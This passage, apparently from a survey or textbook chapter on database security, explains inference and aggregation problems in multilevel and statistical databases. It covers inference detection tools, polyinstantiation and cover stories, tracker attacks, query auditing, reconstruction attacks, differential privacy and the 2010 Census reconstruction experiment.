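Hinke and Delugach illustrate this with a manufacturer of heavy equipment whose shipping records might reveal a secret construction project. The specialist knowledge includes the facts that construction involves digging, pushing and carrying, and that a bucket is for digging, a blade is for pushing and a loader is for carrying or pushing. The tool works back from the project to these activities, then to the parts, and then looks for an order that contains suitable equipment, even if no record mentions construction. In a simpler case, a site orders a spare part that fits only one model of radar, so a reader can infer that the site has that radar.

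The output is the chain of facts that leads to the target, with the source of each fact. If one of the facts comes from the database, the designer may be able to classify it. If all of them are common knowledge, no label will help, and Hinke and Delugach suggest that a false explanation may be the only protection left.

To work, a tool that searches for inferences would need roughly as much knowledge as the adversary. Hinke and Delugach noted that when a search finds nothing, there may be no inference to find, the search may need more time, or a better tool might succeed. A security officer can't tell which is the case.

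Merlin, the detector the project built, did much less than the 1992 design described. According to Ashby and colleagues, it used functional dependencies to look for second paths between attributes in the database's design. It couldn't have found the construction project, because that inference depends on the contents of particular orders. The researchers knew that Merlin missed real inferences, and planned to add other kinds of reasoning and analysis of stored records. To test detection tools, they also built Genie, which generates artificial databases containing known inferences. Nobody has a full list of the inferences a tool should find in a real database, so nobody can say what share it missed.

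### Getting the missing knowledge from elsewhere

Both projects relied on people to write down what users know. In his paper in Notargiacomo, Marks criticises this approach because the designer can never tell when the list of rules is complete. He proposes getting the rules from the stored records, using knowledge discovery, now usually called data mining. A trusted program would compare Low data with High data and report every pattern that connects them. The defender has an advantage because an attacker can mine only the Low data.

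Marks's program would take a lot of computing time and would report many coincidences, which someone would have to review. He suggests classifying the genuine rules as High so that Low users don't learn them. This works only for patterns that those users haven't already noticed.

In 2007 Jessica Staddon, Philippe Golle and Bryce Zimny proposed web-based inference detection, which uses web searches as a proxy for outside knowledge. A search can find a connection that nobody in the organisation thought of, which DISSECT's questions to the designer could miss. In the flight example, a published article might explain which cargoes go with which missions. But a search can find only what someone has put online, so it wouldn't reveal a start date that only Mora's colleagues remember.

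### Two records with one key

Some channels remain no matter how the designer labels the data, because they come from how a database handles keys. Suppose a High user needs to change the cargo on a flight that Low users can already see. If the database overwrites the old value, it puts High data in a Low record. If it raises the record's label, the flight disappears from Low users' view, and they can infer that something about it is now secret. If it refuses the change, High users can't keep their data up to date.

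The usual solution is polyinstantiation, which means storing several versions of a record at different levels. The database treats the label as part of the key, so two records can share a flight number if their labels differ. It can now accept a Low entry for flight 117 and keep both records, which also closes the channel that opened when it refused the entry.

The NCSC's companion volume to the survey by Ashby and colleagues gives a playful example, shown here with one label per record:

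| Flight | From | To | Cargo | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 007 | Roswell | Area 51 | weather balloon debris | Secret |
| 007 | Roswell | Area 51 | alien spacecraft debris | Top Secret |

A user with a Secret clearance sees only the first record, while a user with a Top Secret clearance can see both and has to know that the second is true.

This is simple when someone has created the false record on purpose and only one value differs, but it becomes confusing when there are more versions. Ravi Sandhu of George Mason University, in slides that Notargiacomo includes, uses a table of starships. At the Unclassified level, the *Enterprise* is exploring and its destination is Talos. One Secret record lists it as spying at Talos, and another lists it as exploring at Rigel. A Secret user can't tell from the table which record is right, or whether the ship is in fact spying at Rigel. The NCSC volume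 warns that in some cases no single record contains all the correct values.

Low users have a different problem, because they may act on false data without knowing it. Ordinary databases use keys to make sure everyone gets the same answer about the same thing. A polyinstantiated database gives up this consistency across levels to protect the secret.

### Why a cover story has to be partly true

The weather balloon in the first record is a cover story. Leaving the cargo field blank would make the ground crew curious and might lead them to guess that the cargo was Top Secret. A false value can satisfy their curiosity, but only if it fits what they already know. They may learn the load's size and weight and watch it being loaded, so listing the cargo as "grain" might make them more suspicious. The flight number and route must also be right, or the record won't explain the flight they see.

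Leonard Binns, who worked on computer security at the Department of Defense, examined this problem in his 1992 paper *Inference and Cover Stories*. He points out that a record listing Jones as an engineer does nothing to hide the secret that Smith is a radar technician. The cover story has to be about Smith, but a Low user can also reason from every true detail in it.

Binns describes two ways a cover story can fail. In one, other data contradicts it. For example, an Unclassified record says that a flight is carrying medical supplies to Europe, but other Unclassified tables give the flight's pilot, the pilot's organisation and that organisation's type of mission, which is reconnaissance. A user who follows these links learns the flight's real purpose. This inference channel existed before the cover story was added, and the cover story failed to hide it.

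In the other, the cover story itself creates the channel. An organisation called XYZ specialises in Russian, which is Confidential. The Unclassified version of its record gives the specialty only as "Language", along with XYZ's real telephone number. The inference takes three steps:

1. The user looks up XYZ and reads the number, 555-1234.
2. An Unclassified phone book lists an employee named Smith at that number.
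3. An Unclassified education table shows that Smith studied Russian.

One employee's degree is a strong clue to what the organisation does, though not proof, and several such degrees would leave little doubt. The telephone number was not classified, and releasing it broke no rule.

Binns proposes a check for this kind of channel. For each fact that a cover story protects, the designer checks whether any other attribute in the same record starts a path through other tables that leads back to the fact. In this example the check identifies the telephone number, which then needs its own cover story. A false number would break the path, but anyone who called it would reach the wrong office and might doubt the rest of the record. The check also covers only the fact that the cover story is meant to hide, so the true details in the record may still help a user infer some other secret.

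Cover stories can protect against inference channels that labels can't close, because the false value leads the user to a wrong conclusion even when the user's other premises are public. This protection lasts only as long as the user finds the false value more believable than the evidence against it, and the designer doesn't know all the evidence the user has.

### Making everything High

An organisation can rule out every unauthorised inference by labelling all its data High and giving every user a High clearance. In Denning's terms, the set INVISIBLE is then empty for every user, so it contains nothing that a user could infer. Users can still deduce Acme's sponsors from the travel log, but they are now authorised to know them.

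Ashby and colleagues treat this as one end of a range of possible designs and describe its drawbacks. People receive clearances they shouldn't have and can read secrets unrelated to their work. Whenever the organisation needs to give an unclassified document to an outsider, someone has to review it and lower its label by hand. This design has no inference problem because it hides nothing from its users, which defeats the purpose of a multilevel database.

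## Why did restricting queries fail to stop inference?

Query restriction means refusing queries whose answers could reveal protected data. The most precise results about it concern statistical databases, where users see only totals, counts and averages for groups of people. In multilevel terms, every record is High and these statistics are Low.

These results matter for multilevel databases because statistical databases are easier to defend. A Low user at Acme might connect a client to a project through travel records, trade knowledge or a guess, and nobody can list every possible connection. Someone who sees only totals relies mostly on arithmetic, so the defender knows in advance how the answers can combine. Researchers could therefore prove which restrictions work, but they found that even a statistical database usually leaks if it is useful to honest users.

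Concern about inference came from real data releases. Adam and Wortmann's *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* repeats a report that in 1963 the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois. The list divided the doctors into more than two dozen categories, and then by specialty and area, which made individual doctors identifiable.

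### Subtracting one permitted total from another

Suppose a company with 50 employees lets users query pay totals. An obvious first rule is to refuse any total that covers only a few people. The system must also refuse totals that cover nearly everyone, because a user could subtract the total for 49 employees from the total for all 50 to get the remaining employee's pay. The company therefore gives totals only when between 5 and 45 records match.

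Eight of the employees are physicists, and one of the eight is a woman. If a user asks for the total salary of female physicists, the system refuses because only one record matches. The user can still ask for the total salary of all physicists and the total for male physicists. These queries match eight and seven records, so the system answers both, giving 812,000 and 701,000. The woman earns 812,000 − 701,000 = 111,000.

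This is an individual tracker. Jan Schlörer of the University of Ulm described the method for counts, and in 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, extended it to any statistic that adds up over records. Let C be a description that fits only the target, and let q(C) be the total for the records that match it. If C can be split into "A and B", the user forms T = "A and not B" and computes

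q(C) = q(A) − q(T).

In the example, A is "physicist", B is "woman" and T is "male physicist". The method works whenever A and T each match a permitted number of records. It can also reveal yes-or-no facts, such as whether the woman belongs to a union. The user asks how many physicists are men or union members, and the answer is eight if she belongs and seven if she doesn't.

A smaller department wouldn't be safe either. If the company had only three physicists, the user could ask for the total pay of "accountants or physicists" and subtract the total for "accountants or male physicists". The accountants bring both groups up to the permitted size, and their pay cancels out in the subtraction.

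### One tracker for the whole database

An individual tracker requires some knowledge of the target and a new set of queries for each person. The general tracker, which Denning, Denning and Schwartz introduced, needs neither. The user picks any description T that matches between 10 and 40 of the 50 records, and can then calculate any total that the system refuses because it covers too few people:

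q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(all).

Each employee is either in T or outside it, so the first two terms together count everyone at least once. They count the people in C twice, because those people satisfy both descriptions. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C.

The system won't answer q(all), which covers 50 records, but the user can compute it by adding q(T) and q(not T). The queries for "C or T" and "C or not T" are also permitted. If C matches fewer than 5 people and T matches 10 to 40, then "C or T" matches 10 to 44. The same holds for "C or not T", since "not T" also matches 10 to 40.

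Suppose T is "works in Building 1", which has nothing to do with the female physicist, who works elsewhere:

| Query | Records | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 22 | 1,900,000 |
| Not Building 1 | 28 | 2,500,000 |
| Female physicist, or Building 1 | 23 | 2,011,000 |
| Female physicist, or not Building 1 | 28 | 2,500,000 |

The first two rows add up to a payroll of 4,400,000 and the last two add up to 4,511,000, so the difference is again 111,000. The user can reuse T to calculate anyone else's salary, given a description that fits only that person.

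In general, if the system answers only for groups of k to n − k records out of n, then T must match between 2k and n − 2k records. Such a T always exists if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable groups. For the company, 11 different job titles would be enough. Denning and colleagues note the irony that a varied population makes a database both more useful for statistics and more likely to have a tracker.

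If the company raised k to 13, it would answer queries only about groups of 13 to 37 people, and no general tracker would exist. But a double tracker, which is a pair of overlapping descriptions, can still work for any k up to a third of n. At k = 17 the company would refuse about two-thirds of all group sizes, yet individual trackers would usually still exist.

Finding a tracker takes little effort. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics uniquely identified 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knows ten characteristics of a patient has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to split them when looking for an individual tracker. General trackers are even easier to find. Schlörer calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 percent of the possible groups will work as general trackers, so a user can find one by guessing.

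### Checking a query against earlier ones

The size rule fails because it checks each query separately. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) contrasts databases with operating systems, which can break a complex operation into single accesses and decide on each one. In a database, whether a query is safe also depends on what the user has already learned.

Since trackers use groups that share many members, a system could refuse any query that overlaps too much with an earlier one. Dobkin and colleagues considered queries that each cover exactly k records, where any two may share at most r. They proved that a user who knows no values beforehand needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r queries to find a single value. With groups of ten that may share one record, the user needs at least ten queries, and the paper gives a method that needs only 19 if the database has at least 91 records. If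 the groups may share three records, the lower bound falls to four.

Limiting the overlap between queries slows an attacker only a little and seriously hinders legitimate work. A hospital could not release totals both for all its patients and for those who had a particular operation, because the second group lies entirely within the first. Adam and Wortmann add that several users can get around the limit by colluding, each asking queries that don't overlap with their own earlier ones. Denning and Schlorer concluded in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that the control was of no practical interest.

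Users can infer individual values even when they can't choose their own groups. Dobkin and colleagues give an example with nine political donors and twelve published totals, grouped by industry, party, region and how much favour the administration showed the donor. Each total covers exactly three donors. The medium-favour group gave 246,000 and the western group gave 330,000. The two groups share two donors, so the third donor in the western group gave 84,000 more than the third donor in the medium-favour group. Combining such differences gives each donor's exact contribution.

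A more thorough defence is to record every answer and work out what they reveal together. Chin and Ozsoyoglu designed a program for this, called the audit expert, which treats each answered total as an equation. If a new answer would let someone solve the equations for one person's value, the program refuses the query. It would have refused the physicist query that completed the tracker.

The audit expert prevents exact disclosure through sums, but it doesn't prevent close estimates. It will also release the total for two people, and either of them can subtract their own salary to find the other's. The time to check each query grows with the square of the number of records, so the method suits only small databases. What it can release also depends on the order of the queries, because answering an unimportant question early may force it to refuse an important one later. Choosing the largest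 safe set of statistics in advance is NP-complete, as is finding an optimal safe labeling of a multilevel database.

The program must also take into account which values are possible. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives three equations: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the unknowns can be any numbers, the equations have many solutions and nobody's value is exposed. But if each unknown records whether a person has a disease, it can only be 0 or 1. The last two equations show that x and y are equal. They can't both be 1, because x, y and w add up to 1, so both are 0. That makes w and z both 1, so those two people have the disease.

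Census offices instead decided in advance which statistics to publish. In one of Denning and Schlorer's tables, a column has the counts 7, 1, 27 and 3 and a total of 38. Hiding only the 1, which describes a single person, fails because readers can calculate it from the other numbers (38 − 7 − 27 − 3 = 1). The office must also hide a second number in that column, and then one more in each of those two rows, because the row totals would otherwise reveal both hidden numbers. Another approach, partitioning, sorts people into fixed groups of at least two and allows queries only about whole groups or combinations of them. This gives strong protection, but it can require the office to withhold column totals that would have harmed nobody.

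### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can itself reveal information, which the systems described so far don't take into account. Suppose a database holds three numbers, a, b and c, and a user learns that the largest is 7. The user then asks for the larger of a and b. If that is also 7, the answer doesn't reveal any individual value, because either a or b could be the 7. If it is less than 7, the answer would reveal that c is 7, so the system refuses. But a user who knows this rule can conclude from the refusal that c is 7.

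The clerk who probed a department's spending limit exploited the same effect. In both cases, the system's response depends on secret data.

One of Shmatikov's examples shows how a refusal can expose several values at once. Every number lies between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any answer that would confine a number to a range of 1 or less. The system refuses a user's request for the sum of d1 and d2. The sum must be very small or very large, so d1 and d2 are both at most 1 or both at least 99. The user then asks for the sum of d2 and d3. The system checks this query without accounting for its earlier refusal, and answers 50. Now d2 can't be 99 or more, so d1 and d2 lie between 0 and 1, and d3 lies between 49 and 50.

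In *Denials leak information*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) develop a repair called simulatable auditing, which they first published in 2005. The system decides whether to answer by looking only at the earlier queries, the earlier answers and the new query, not at the new query's true answer. The user has the same information and could have predicted the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing about the data.

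For plain sums of numbers without known limits, this condition requires no extra refusals. The audit expert already meets it, because it looks only at which records each query covers, not at their values. For other queries, the condition can force many more refusals, because the system has to refuse whenever *any* answer that fits the earlier ones would expose someone. After saying that the largest of a, b and c is 7, it must always refuse to give the larger of a and b, even when the true answer is a harmless 7. In Shmatikov's example, it must refuse the sum of d1 and d2 even as a first query, because the sum might be 0. The same is true of every sum in that database, so a strict auditor would never release one.

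A system can relax the rule by ignoring exposures that are unlikely enough, but then it has to assume how likely the user thinks each value is. Mixing query types adds to the difficulty. For example, if three numbers add up to 15, asking for their maximum is dangerous only because it might be 5, which would reveal that all three are 5. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, a later paper, proposes a mechanism that handles sums, maxima, minima and deviations together and is meant to avoid leaking information through refusals.

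### Refusing or lying

Computer scientists studied the same dilemma in databases that answer factual questions, which resemble multilevel systems more closely than tables of totals do. In their approach, known as controlled query evaluation, the system keeps a log of its past answers and the user's assumed prior knowledge. Before each answer, it checks whether the log and the new answer together would logically imply a secret. If so, it can refuse to answer or give a false answer.

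In *Answering Queries without Revealing Secrets*, George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet (1983) compared several rules for deciding when a system should refuse to answer a query, and proved that one of them is safe even if the user knows which facts the system is protecting. If Acme's system refuses to say whether client C4 sponsors project P12 only when the answer is yes, a refusal reveals that the answer is yes, so to be safe the system must also refuse when the answer is no.

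Lying avoids refusals but can lead to contradictions. Suppose a Low user knows that P12 has exactly one sponsor, and that it is C2, C4 or C7. The system must keep the user from concluding that any particular one is the sponsor. If it answers "no" about all three, the user knows that at least one answer is false. If it answers "no" about only two, the user concludes that the third is the sponsor. A system that only lies must therefore also keep the user from learning that at least one of the secrets is true, which this user already knows.

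Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti (2004), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Known Policies by Combining Lying and Refusal*, proposed a system that tells the truth if that is safe, lies if the truth would reveal a secret but the lie would not, and refuses if both would. When the user asks about C2, C4 and C7 in that order, the system answers "no" about C2. This answer may be false, but it leaves two candidates. The system then refuses to answer about C4, because "yes" would point to C4 and "no" to C7, and it refuses about C7 for the same reason. The user gets the same three responses whichever client is the real sponsor, so even someone who knows the method can't work out which one it is. A system that could only refuse would have had to refuse all three questions.

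Cover stories are lies of this kind, and they have the same drawback, because Low users may act on them. The method also requires a log for each user. Two users who ask the same questions in a different order receive different lies, and may discover them by comparing answers. The protection is only as good as the system's assumptions about what the user knew at the start. Bonatti returned to this problem in *A False Sense of Security* (2022), which found weaknesses in more recent methods of protecting knowledge bases that came partly from describing the attacker in too little detail.

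### How much noise would be enough?

Instead of refusing some queries, a system can answer all of them slightly wrongly, by adding random noise to each answer, rounding it, or calculating it from a sample of the records. Drawing new noise each time fails quickly, because a user can repeat a query many times and average out the noise. Denning and Schlorer recommend always giving the same answer to the same query, but a user can phrase one query in many ways, and the system has to recognise that they are equivalent.

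By 1989 Adam and Wortmann had found that no single method prevented both exact disclosure and good estimates of confidential values. Some methods based on noise prevented exact disclosure and gave administrators some control over how good the estimates could be. Nobody had yet established how much noise was necessary.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim answered this in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, 0 or 1, such as whether they have a certain disease. A user names any group of people and receives the number of 1s in it, with an error of at most E.

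A user who can ask about every possible group and has unlimited computing time can recover all but 4E of the bits. The user looks for any list of n bits whose count for every group is within E of the system's answer. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies. The people whom the user's list wrongly marks 1 form a group whose true count is 0, so the system's answer for that group was at most E. The list's count is within E of that answer, so the list wrongly marks at most 2E people 1. By the same argument, it wrongly marks at most 2E people 0. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 10, the user gets at least 960 bits right.

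There are too many groups for anyone to ask about them all, but Dinur and Nissim also proved a second result that poses a more practical threat. If the error is much smaller than the square root of n, a user can recover almost all the bits by asking about a modest number of random groups, roughly n times the square of its logarithm. An efficient program finds fractional values that fit the answers and rounds each one to 0 or 1. For a database of 10,000 people, the square root is 100, so errors of a few people per answer would give almost no protection against someone who can ask enough questions.

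The theorem rules out a database that answers a very large number of questions, all of them accurately, and still keeps its records secret. This holds however the system chooses its errors, including by rounding. A system that answers only a few queries can protect its records with less noise. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes reconstruction as one of several attacks that extract private details from seemingly harmless statistics.

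### Why outside knowledge defeats an absolute promise

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases or The Case for Differential Privacy* (2010), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor showed that no useful database can meet this standard.

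Suppose a user has read that Lind earns 4,000 more than the average acoustics engineer, but doesn't know the average. Once a statistical office publishes that average, the user can calculate Lind's salary. This works even if Lind was never in the survey and the office protected every record in its database perfectly.

The general proof works in a similar way. A useful database gives users answers they could not have predicted. Someone could use such an answer as a key to encrypt a secret about Lind. The encrypted secret is unreadable by itself, but anyone who has it can query the database for the key and decrypt it. So for every useful database, there is some piece of outside knowledge that turns a harmless answer into a disclosure.

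The proof shows only that such knowledge could exist, not how often real users have it, and an encrypted message of this kind is contrived. But the searches for inference channels had left open whether better tools could one day guarantee that users would learn nothing secret. Dwork and Naor's result shows that a designer can't promise this without making some assumption about outside knowledge, however good the tools become.

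### What differential privacy promises instead

Differential privacy, which Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, replaces Dalenius's ideal with an achievable guarantee. The results will be almost equally likely whether or not your record is in the database, though someone may still learn something about you.

Let M be a randomised method of answering queries, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

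Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits the loss of privacy, so smaller values give better protection. At ε = 0.1, including your record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, or about 1.105. If an insurer that sees the published results would have a 10 percent chance of raising your premium without your record in the data, including it raises that chance to at most about 11 percent. This limit holds whatever else the insurer knows, because the definition compares two databases and does not depend on the reader. In the salary example, the user still learns what Lind earns, but would have learned it even without Lind's record.

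The standard way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so a noise scale of 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.1, the average size of the error is 10, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 8 physicists useless.

Privacy losses add up over successive answers. If two answers use independent noise, the probability of seeing both is the product of their probabilities. One person's record can change the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can change the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. This is expected, because averaging a hundred noisy answers to the same question removes most of the noise. If a small chance of failure is acceptable,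 a more refined analysis shows that the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

A system can therefore set a total budget for ε and stop answering when users have used it up. Users who might collude have to share one budget. Refusing a query that would exceed the budget reveals nothing if the system sets the budget, and how much of it each query uses, without looking at the data. Machine learning engineers use the same accounting. *Auditing Private Prediction* examines systems in which several models train on separate parts of a dataset and vote on each prediction, and the system adds noise to the votes before it releases the winning prediction. The paper reports leakage in Rényi differential privacy, a variant better suited to adding up losses over many queries.

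Differential privacy is a poor fit for a multilevel database. A ground crew needs the actual flight number and cargo weight, and noisy values could be dangerous. The definition also protects individual records, while many High facts are about the organisation. At Acme, the degrees of the whole staff might reveal a critical technology. A noisy count of 200 acoustics graduates, give or take 10, would reveal it just as well. The privacy guarantee would still hold, because no single employee's record changes the count much.

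### Reconstructing the 2010 Census

The US Census Bureau tested the reconstruction threat on its own publications. For the 2010 Census, it had swapped some households' records between areas and then published billions of statistics from the altered file, many of them for single blocks. Each published count for a block is an equation about its residents. Software can search for a list of residents, each with a sex, age, race and ethnicity, that satisfies all the equations.

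In its early reports on the experiment, the Bureau said the reconstructed records exactly matched the confidential ones for 46 percent of the population. By linking the reconstructed records to commercial data that included names, it could correctly identify 17 percent of the population, or about 52 million people.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that the Bureau had not compared these figures with the matches expected by chance. A guess that a block of several hundred people includes a 35-year-old woman will often be right by luck, and assigning her the block's most common race and ethnicity will often get those right too. Their simulation suggested that chance would produce most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

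The Bureau's team has since published stronger results. Abowd, Adams, Ashmead and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, report that in 70 percent of blocks, an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record is correct. Those blocks tend to be small and together contain 97 million people, a little under a third of the population. Within them, the attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from the most common combination in their block.

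This largely answers the objection about chance for that group, since guessing the most common combination would be wrong for everyone in it. People can still disagree about the harm, because the attacker must already have a person's name, address, sex and age from another source, and learns only their race and ethnicity. Researchers who depend on accurate figures for small areas may reasonably doubt that preventing this is worth adding errors to the data.

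The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 Census, and the 2025 study reports that the new system resists the reconstruction attack. But the Bureau wanted figures accurate enough for drawing electoral districts, so in June 2021 it set ε at 17.14 for the data on people in its redistricting files. At that setting, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 28 million. This formal guarantee is very weak, so the case for the system's safety rests mainly on how it performs against attacks people have tried.

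## How can a collection be secret when its parts are not?

In an aggregation problem, Low users may read any one item, but the organisation wants to keep the collection secret. This is the reverse of a statistical database, which hides individual records and publishes facts about the group. When the secret is a link between two items, called a data association, a designer can protect it with an ordinary label. For cardinal aggregation, where the secret comes from having many items of one kind, Ashby and colleagues found only partial measures.

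### Storing the link in its own table

Acme keeps its pairings of clients and projects in a High table, Client-Project. When a High user joins this table to the two Low ones, the database gives the result a label that dominates the labels of all the data in it, so the combined list is High without anyone having to classify it. Acme treats pay the same way, by moving salaries out of the employee table into a separate table with a higher label. Denning and Lunt both recommended this design, which works because a database can store and label the link.

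A company whose database has no labels can instead let only selected users read the linking table. This protection is weaker, because those users can copy the pairings and pass them on. It also doesn't limit how much data a user can read, so a budget clerk who is kept out of the sales data can still read the entire budget.

The open tables must not reveal the link in some other way, such as through a second path or by listing their records in the same order. Yazun Al-Eifan and T. Y. Lin, in the collection Burns edited, studied cases where the order itself is the secret. Their example is a sentence that says where information about a secret weapon is. Someone who sees its words in alphabetical order learns very little.

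One proposed measure scores how thoroughly a list has been scrambled. Five items in their original order score 2.025, and the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 scores 0, the most scrambled result in the example. But that order just moves every item by the same number of places, wrapping around at the end. If a table listed five employees' salaries in this shifted order, a user who knew one employee's salary could work out the shift and match the other four.

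### What does a limit on quantity protect?

The standard example of cardinal aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is Unclassified and the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency is trying to hide. It could be the size of the whole staff, the size of each office, the identity of certain employees, or their special skills. These secrets need different limits on how many entries a reader can see. A reader would need most of the book to estimate the total staff, but a dozen entries might reveal the size of a small office, and one entry might identify an employee.

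The Army's troop list raises the same difficulty. Information about each unit is Unclassified, even if its mission is classified, but the list of all units is classified. It is hard to get anyone to decide how many units a list can include before it becomes secret. If the aim is to hide the Army's fighting strength, a list of the combat units would reveal it, because what each type of unit can do is public information. A longer list of support units might reveal much less, though Ashby and colleagues wonder whether someone could work out the fighting strength from the communications units alone.

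In a communications network, a report that one circuit is down is harmless. A list of every failed circuit could show that the network temporarily depends on a single link, which an enemy could then attack. How many reports the enemy would need depends on the network's layout. Ashby and colleagues suggest that one or two would not be enough for an effective attack, but if three circuits join two sites and two of them fail, a reader who knows the layout can identify the critical link from those two reports.

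In all three cases, the danger depends on which items someone has as well as how many. Acme has the same problem with its rule about degrees and majors, which is meant to hide the company's critical technologies. Nobody can enforce the rule until someone decides whom it covers, and Ashby and colleagues ask whether that should be everyone on one project, ten employees, ten percent of employees, or all employees with blue eyes.

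Some officials do choose a number. Vicky Ashby of MITRE examined many military classification guides and described them at the 1991 workshop whose papers Burns collected. In some Army systems, up to five records were Unclassified and more than five were Secret, as was any total or average calculated from more than five. Participants discussed several ways to enforce this:

- disabling totals and averages for Low users
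- limiting those calculations to five records
- allowing only queries that someone had written and checked in advance
- raising an alarm when a Low user requested too many records

A limit on each query doesn't stop a user from running a second query for five different records. Some participants also thought the rule should protect what a reader could infer from the records. Ashby had found a clear case in the guides, where individual cargo movements were not classified but the plan behind them was. Three movements on the same route may reveal a good deal more about the plan than six on unrelated routes.

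Ashby and colleagues report that Catherine Meadows went further and considered cardinal aggregation rules fundamentally unsound. They add that it is unsurprising if nobody can find an effective mechanism for an unsound policy.

The rules persist because organisations need the individual items to be Low. Engineers must report a failed circuit to people without clearances, and outsiders must be able to telephone the agency. Ashby and colleagues trace most of these rules to the conflict between protecting information and dealing efficiently with outside organisations. An official who can't classify the entries and doesn't want to publish the book may settle for a crude limit, even if nobody can defend the exact number.

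### Dividing the records among users

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 records and considers any collection of more than 300 of them sensitive. Ashby and colleagues describe dividing the records into ten blocks of 100 and giving each user access to at most three blocks. No user can then read more than 300 records, no matter how many queries they run or how long they wait.

This denies each honest user access to 700 records that are individually harmless. Someone who needs a telephone number in a block they aren't permitted to see can't get it. Administrators also have to revise the blocks and permissions as records and staff change.

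The limit applies to each user separately, so it fails if users collude. If one user reads blocks 1 to 3 and another reads blocks 4 to 6, together they have 600 records, twice the limit. Four users could cover all ten blocks. Each user reads only what the system permits, and they can exchange the results on paper, so they don't need to defeat any security mechanism.

Giving every Low user the same three blocks would prevent this, because pooling identical records adds nothing. But no Low user could then read the other 700 records, so the organisation would in effect have classified them as High, which is another technique Ashby and colleagues describe. With 1,000 records and a limit of 300, an organisation must either let Low users as a group read most of the collection or keep 700 records from all of them.

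### Raising one item from each sensitive set

The cost can be much lower if only certain combinations are sensitive. Lin developed a method for this case, which Ashby and colleagues illustrate with ten items and four sensitive sets:

- A, B, C
- A, C, F
- D, F, Y, Z
- E, F, G, H

The designer can protect all four sets by raising A and F to High. Every set then has a High member, so Low users can't complete any of them, even if they pool everything they can read. The other eight items stay Low. Raising a single item would not be enough, because the sets {A, B, C} and {D, F, Y, Z} have no member in common.

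Raising either C and F or B and F works equally well, since F alone covers the last three sets. If Low users need A and F most, the owner can instead keep those two Low and raise the other eight. The method finds the possible choices, but the owner has to decide which items matter most to Low users.

Mathematicians call a selection such as A and F a hitting set because it includes at least one member of every set on a list. Deciding whether there is a hitting set of a given size is NP-complete, like finding the least restrictive safe labeling for a database. For ten items, a designer can find the smallest hitting set by hand.

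The limit of 300 records also fits this description if every group of 301 records is a sensitive set. A selection that leaves 301 records Low misses one of those groups, so the smallest hitting set has 700 records. Lin's method therefore doesn't reduce the number of records that must be High when every record counts the same. Ashby and colleagues note that Lin was dealing with data association, not cardinal aggregation.

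One sensitive set can also contain another. In a paper that Lunt (1990) included in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, Lin considers six Unclassified items. The first two together are Confidential, the first four together are Secret, and all six together are Top Secret. His procedure starts with the smallest sensitive set, treats it as a single new item, and then does the same with the next larger set.

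This deals with every sensitive set that someone has listed, but the six items end up as one Top Secret item, and a security officer or a special program has to control the release of each part. Lin conceded that the existing ways of controlling those releases were not very satisfactory.

### Keeping a history of what each user has read

An organisation can also leave every record Low and limit how many each user reads. A telephone operator does this informally by giving callers individual numbers but not the whole book. The operator can check that callers know the name and workplace of the person they want to reach, and may notice someone who calls forty times in a day. Ashby and colleagues consider this approach workable for a telephone book, but not where there are too many requests for a person to review.

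Wilson proposed labeling a prepared query High if it returns a large part of a collection and Low if it returns a few records. This would label large results correctly, but a Low user could gather a large part of the collection by running the small query repeatedly. The operator would still need to remember earlier queries.

LOCK Data Views, a secure database that Honeywell designed in the late 1980s, was an early attempt to account for past queries. It keeps a history of which files it has used to answer Low users' queries. A designer can write rules that apply to a collection but not to its individual members, and the system checks these rules after assembling an answer and before releasing it. Once Low users have had access to enough files to compromise something more secret, the system raises the level of the answer, of the process making the query, or of the file itself. Raising the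 file's level also prevents Low users who have read very little from reading it.

In 1994 Amihai Motro, Donald Marks and Sushil Jajodia proposed a more precise count. The security officer describes a sensitive group of records, such as all employees in Building 1, and sets how many of them any one user may see. The system tracks which records it has disclosed to each user, so reading the same record twice counts only once.

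Suppose the limit is 300 records and a user has already seen 280. The user's next query would return 40 records, 15 of which the user has not seen. The system answers, and the count rises to 295. If the system had counted all 40, the total would have reached 320 and it would have refused a harmless query.

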